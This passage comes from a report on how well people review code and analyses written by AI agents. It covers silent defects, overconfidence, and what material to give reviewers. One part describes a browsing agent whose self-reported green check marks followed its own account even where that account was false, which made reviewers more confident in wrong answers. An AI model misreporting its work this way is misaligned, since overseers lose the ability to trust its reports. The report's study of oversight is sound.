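| An approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the last test reveals the defect. A refund of 15 would reveal it too, but the tester would have to work out that the total should be 35. When the refund equals the charge, the correct total is obviously zero.

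Participants found and fixed this defect more often than any other.

| Task | Silent defect | Case that reveals it | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room bookings | Merges classes that run back to back | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops a member's second class as a duplicate | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Keeps the first reading for a machine, not the latest | Two readings arrive out of order | 4 of 12 |
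| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request appears further down | 5 of 11 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

In total they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Several of these types of defect also occur in data pipelines. For example, the attendance code removed duplicates using the wrong key, and the equipment code mishandled late updates.

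Participants' confidence did little to indicate which solutions were wrong. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more defects. Skill in Python was associated with success. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

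### Where review broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues checked the logs to see how far each participant got with each silent defect. The 43 misses break down as follows.

| How far the participant got | Misses |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
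| Got a result that showed the defect, and misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Most participants who missed a defect had done some extra checking, but in 34 of the 43 misses they never produced a result that could have exposed it. They fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they did produce such a result, and two of the 36 for which they didn't. One participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags task never mixed capitals with lower case, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

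These figures suggest that reviewers mainly need help finding the right test. Giving everyone that test would probably help less than the figures imply, because the reviewers who thought of it themselves may also have been better at interpreting the result.

### How far the 39% carries over

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Without the billing task it would be 32%, and without the room-booking task it would be 46%. The functions were also short, whereas a reviewer of a pipeline has to follow data through many steps. Most participants were intermediate programmers, and they worked in a laboratory wearing eye-tracking glasses. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks like these.

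The study also didn't test how well the same people review human-written code, so it can't show that agents' mistakes are especially hard to spot. The four engineers in the *ArrivalBench* comparison wrote pipelines but didn't review any. Reviewers miss many errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which scientific peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training the reviewers helped little.

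### Analysts, programmers and marketing staff

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) is the closest study to everyday data work. In it, 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL each answered 12 database questions. Ten wrote their own queries, and the other ten used a tool in which GPT-4o wrote a query for them to check and edit.

The group with the tool took 31% less time per question but got only 46% right, compared with 64% for the group without it. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one participant whose tool kept timing out. In both groups, more than half of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten tool users submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams and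 returned 39 instead of 21. The study did not save the tool's first drafts, so nobody can tell how many wrong queries the participants caught. OpenAI has since released far stronger models.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well programmers judge assertions, a kind of test in which a line of code stops the program if a stated condition is false. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, assertions written by the old models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. People who review tests written by an agent are therefore likely to approve many wrong ones.

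Suppose 100 of 1,000 assertions are wrong and reviewers judge them at these rates. They would accept 51 of the wrong ones and about 665 of the 900 correct ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% before review to 7% of those accepted, and reviewers would reject about 235 correct ones. Real reviewers might do better or worse, because half the assertions in the experiment were wrong and people may judge differently when errors are rare.

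One wrong assertion was meant to check a function that lists the values two lists have in common. It failed only if the first list contained a shared value twice, and just 10% of the programmers who saw it rejected it. As with the attendance code, they would have needed to try an input with a repeated value.

People without programming experience have to rely on a description of the analysis. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals plain-language descriptions of analyses by Llama 3.1. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best reviewers earned a bonus. Even so, participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and every participant missed some serious ones. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. For example, most didn't object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored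 holidays. This suggests that such reviewers may also miss silent failures in pipelines, where the problem is often a missing row or filter.

The studies disagree about whether skill helps. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or expertise in Python predicted accuracy. They had a larger sample than Dissanayake and colleagues, who studied six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But Kaufman and Murali's participants only had to judge a line of code, while those in the smaller study also had to repair a program, and programming skill should matter more for repair.

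The studies also disagree about whether correct judgments take longer than mistaken ones. Kaufman and Murali's programmers, with no repairs to make, took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to mistakenly accept one. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, wrong answers took longer than right ones in both groups, probably because people got stuck on the hard questions. A manager therefore can't judge a review by how long it took.

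### Explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Having the agent explain its work may not help reviewers judge it more accurately. When Kaufman and Murali added comments describing each assertion, accuracy didn't improve overall. Comments that left out one of the conditions made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment.

Breaking the explanation into steps can help reviewers catch simple flaws. In one of Virk and Liu's tasks, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed this when the explanation was ordinary text, and eight of nine noticed when it was divided into steps. When the researchers also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed. For most other flaws, the steps made little difference.

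In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people in data-related work to rate the accuracy of ten statements about visits to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One of these gave the share of traffic from email for people aged 45 to 70, but the analysis had left out the age filter.

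| What participants saw | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The code and its output as well | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The steps and results, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The strong result in the last row mostly shows that people trust red marks, because the researchers had marked the errors. Silent failures have no such marks, so the code condition is a fairer test. In that condition, the average participant was undecided about the wrong statements.

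*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of an assumption list. Twelve employees of a technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent that used GPT-5. They saw the agent's log for every answer. For half of the answers, they also saw a list of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions.

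With the lists, participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But overall accuracy barely changed (77% compared with 73%), and people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6). The researchers suspect this confidence came from the green check marks, which followed the agent's own account even where it was false. Twelve participants are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to let an agent mark its own requirements as met.

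Reviewers who know the subject often go back to the data. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, and four opened them in a separate viewer, including one who had asked for an interactive view and received only static plots. A case study, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research* (2026), found that catching the agent's errors took detailed knowledge of how the dataset was organized.

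### What to give a reviewer

Most misses happened because nobody ran a test that would have exposed the error, so the review material should include one. Suppose an agent, while tidying up the shop's revenue query, changes the left join back to an inner join. The reviewer could receive the following.

| Item | For the shop's report |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement | Every order that was not cancelled counts. Orders with no customer go under "No region". |
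| Case built to break it | One order of 200 with no customer. Expected: No region 200. Actual: an empty report. |
| Difference in the data | On the same month's files, revenue falls from 450 to 250. Order 1003 has gone. |
| Difference in the code | `LEFT JOIN customers` is now `JOIN customers`. |

A reviewer can easily overlook the one-word difference in the code in a long list of edits, but the difference in the data is obvious.

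The requirement should be written in short, separate clauses, in the words of the person who asked for the report. Kaufman and Murali had ten programmers think aloud, and the programmers tended to find assertions easier when they could compare them with the description clause by clause. The reviewer, not the agent, should decide whether each clause is met.

The breaking case should be small enough that the right answer is obvious, like the refund that equals the charge. Other cases to try, based on the defects in the Python tasks, include a value exactly on a boundary, one person in two groups, updates out of order, and the same name capitalized differently. An agent can propose cases, but the expected answer has to come from the requirement. It also seems sensible for reviewers to write down the answer they expect before they see the actual one, because five participants misread the result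 that revealed the defect.

**The difference in the data** is a list of the rows that appear, disappear or change when the new code runs on the same input as the old code, with the largest amounts first. A new pipeline has no old version, so the reviewer needs the differences between one step and the next. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (2025) proposes that pipelines store a summary of the data at each step, so that engineers can compare both steps and runs.

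This comparison and the breaking case can't replace each other. If nobody returned anything last month, code that ignores refunds gives the same output as code that subtracts them. *DiffTestGen* (2026) addresses a similar gap for software changes by generating tests on which the old and new versions behave differently. The breaking case, in turn, covers only the risks that somebody thought of.

Reviewers can see from the code diff why the data changed, and they may also find a fault that neither the test case nor the month's data triggers.

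None of these studies gave reviewers all four items, so how much the full set would help is unknown. A company can find out by planting faults in some of the pipelines it sends for review and counting how many are corrected. Telling reviewers which faults they missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, but participants did extra checks equally often in both rounds and recognized far more of the defects in the second.
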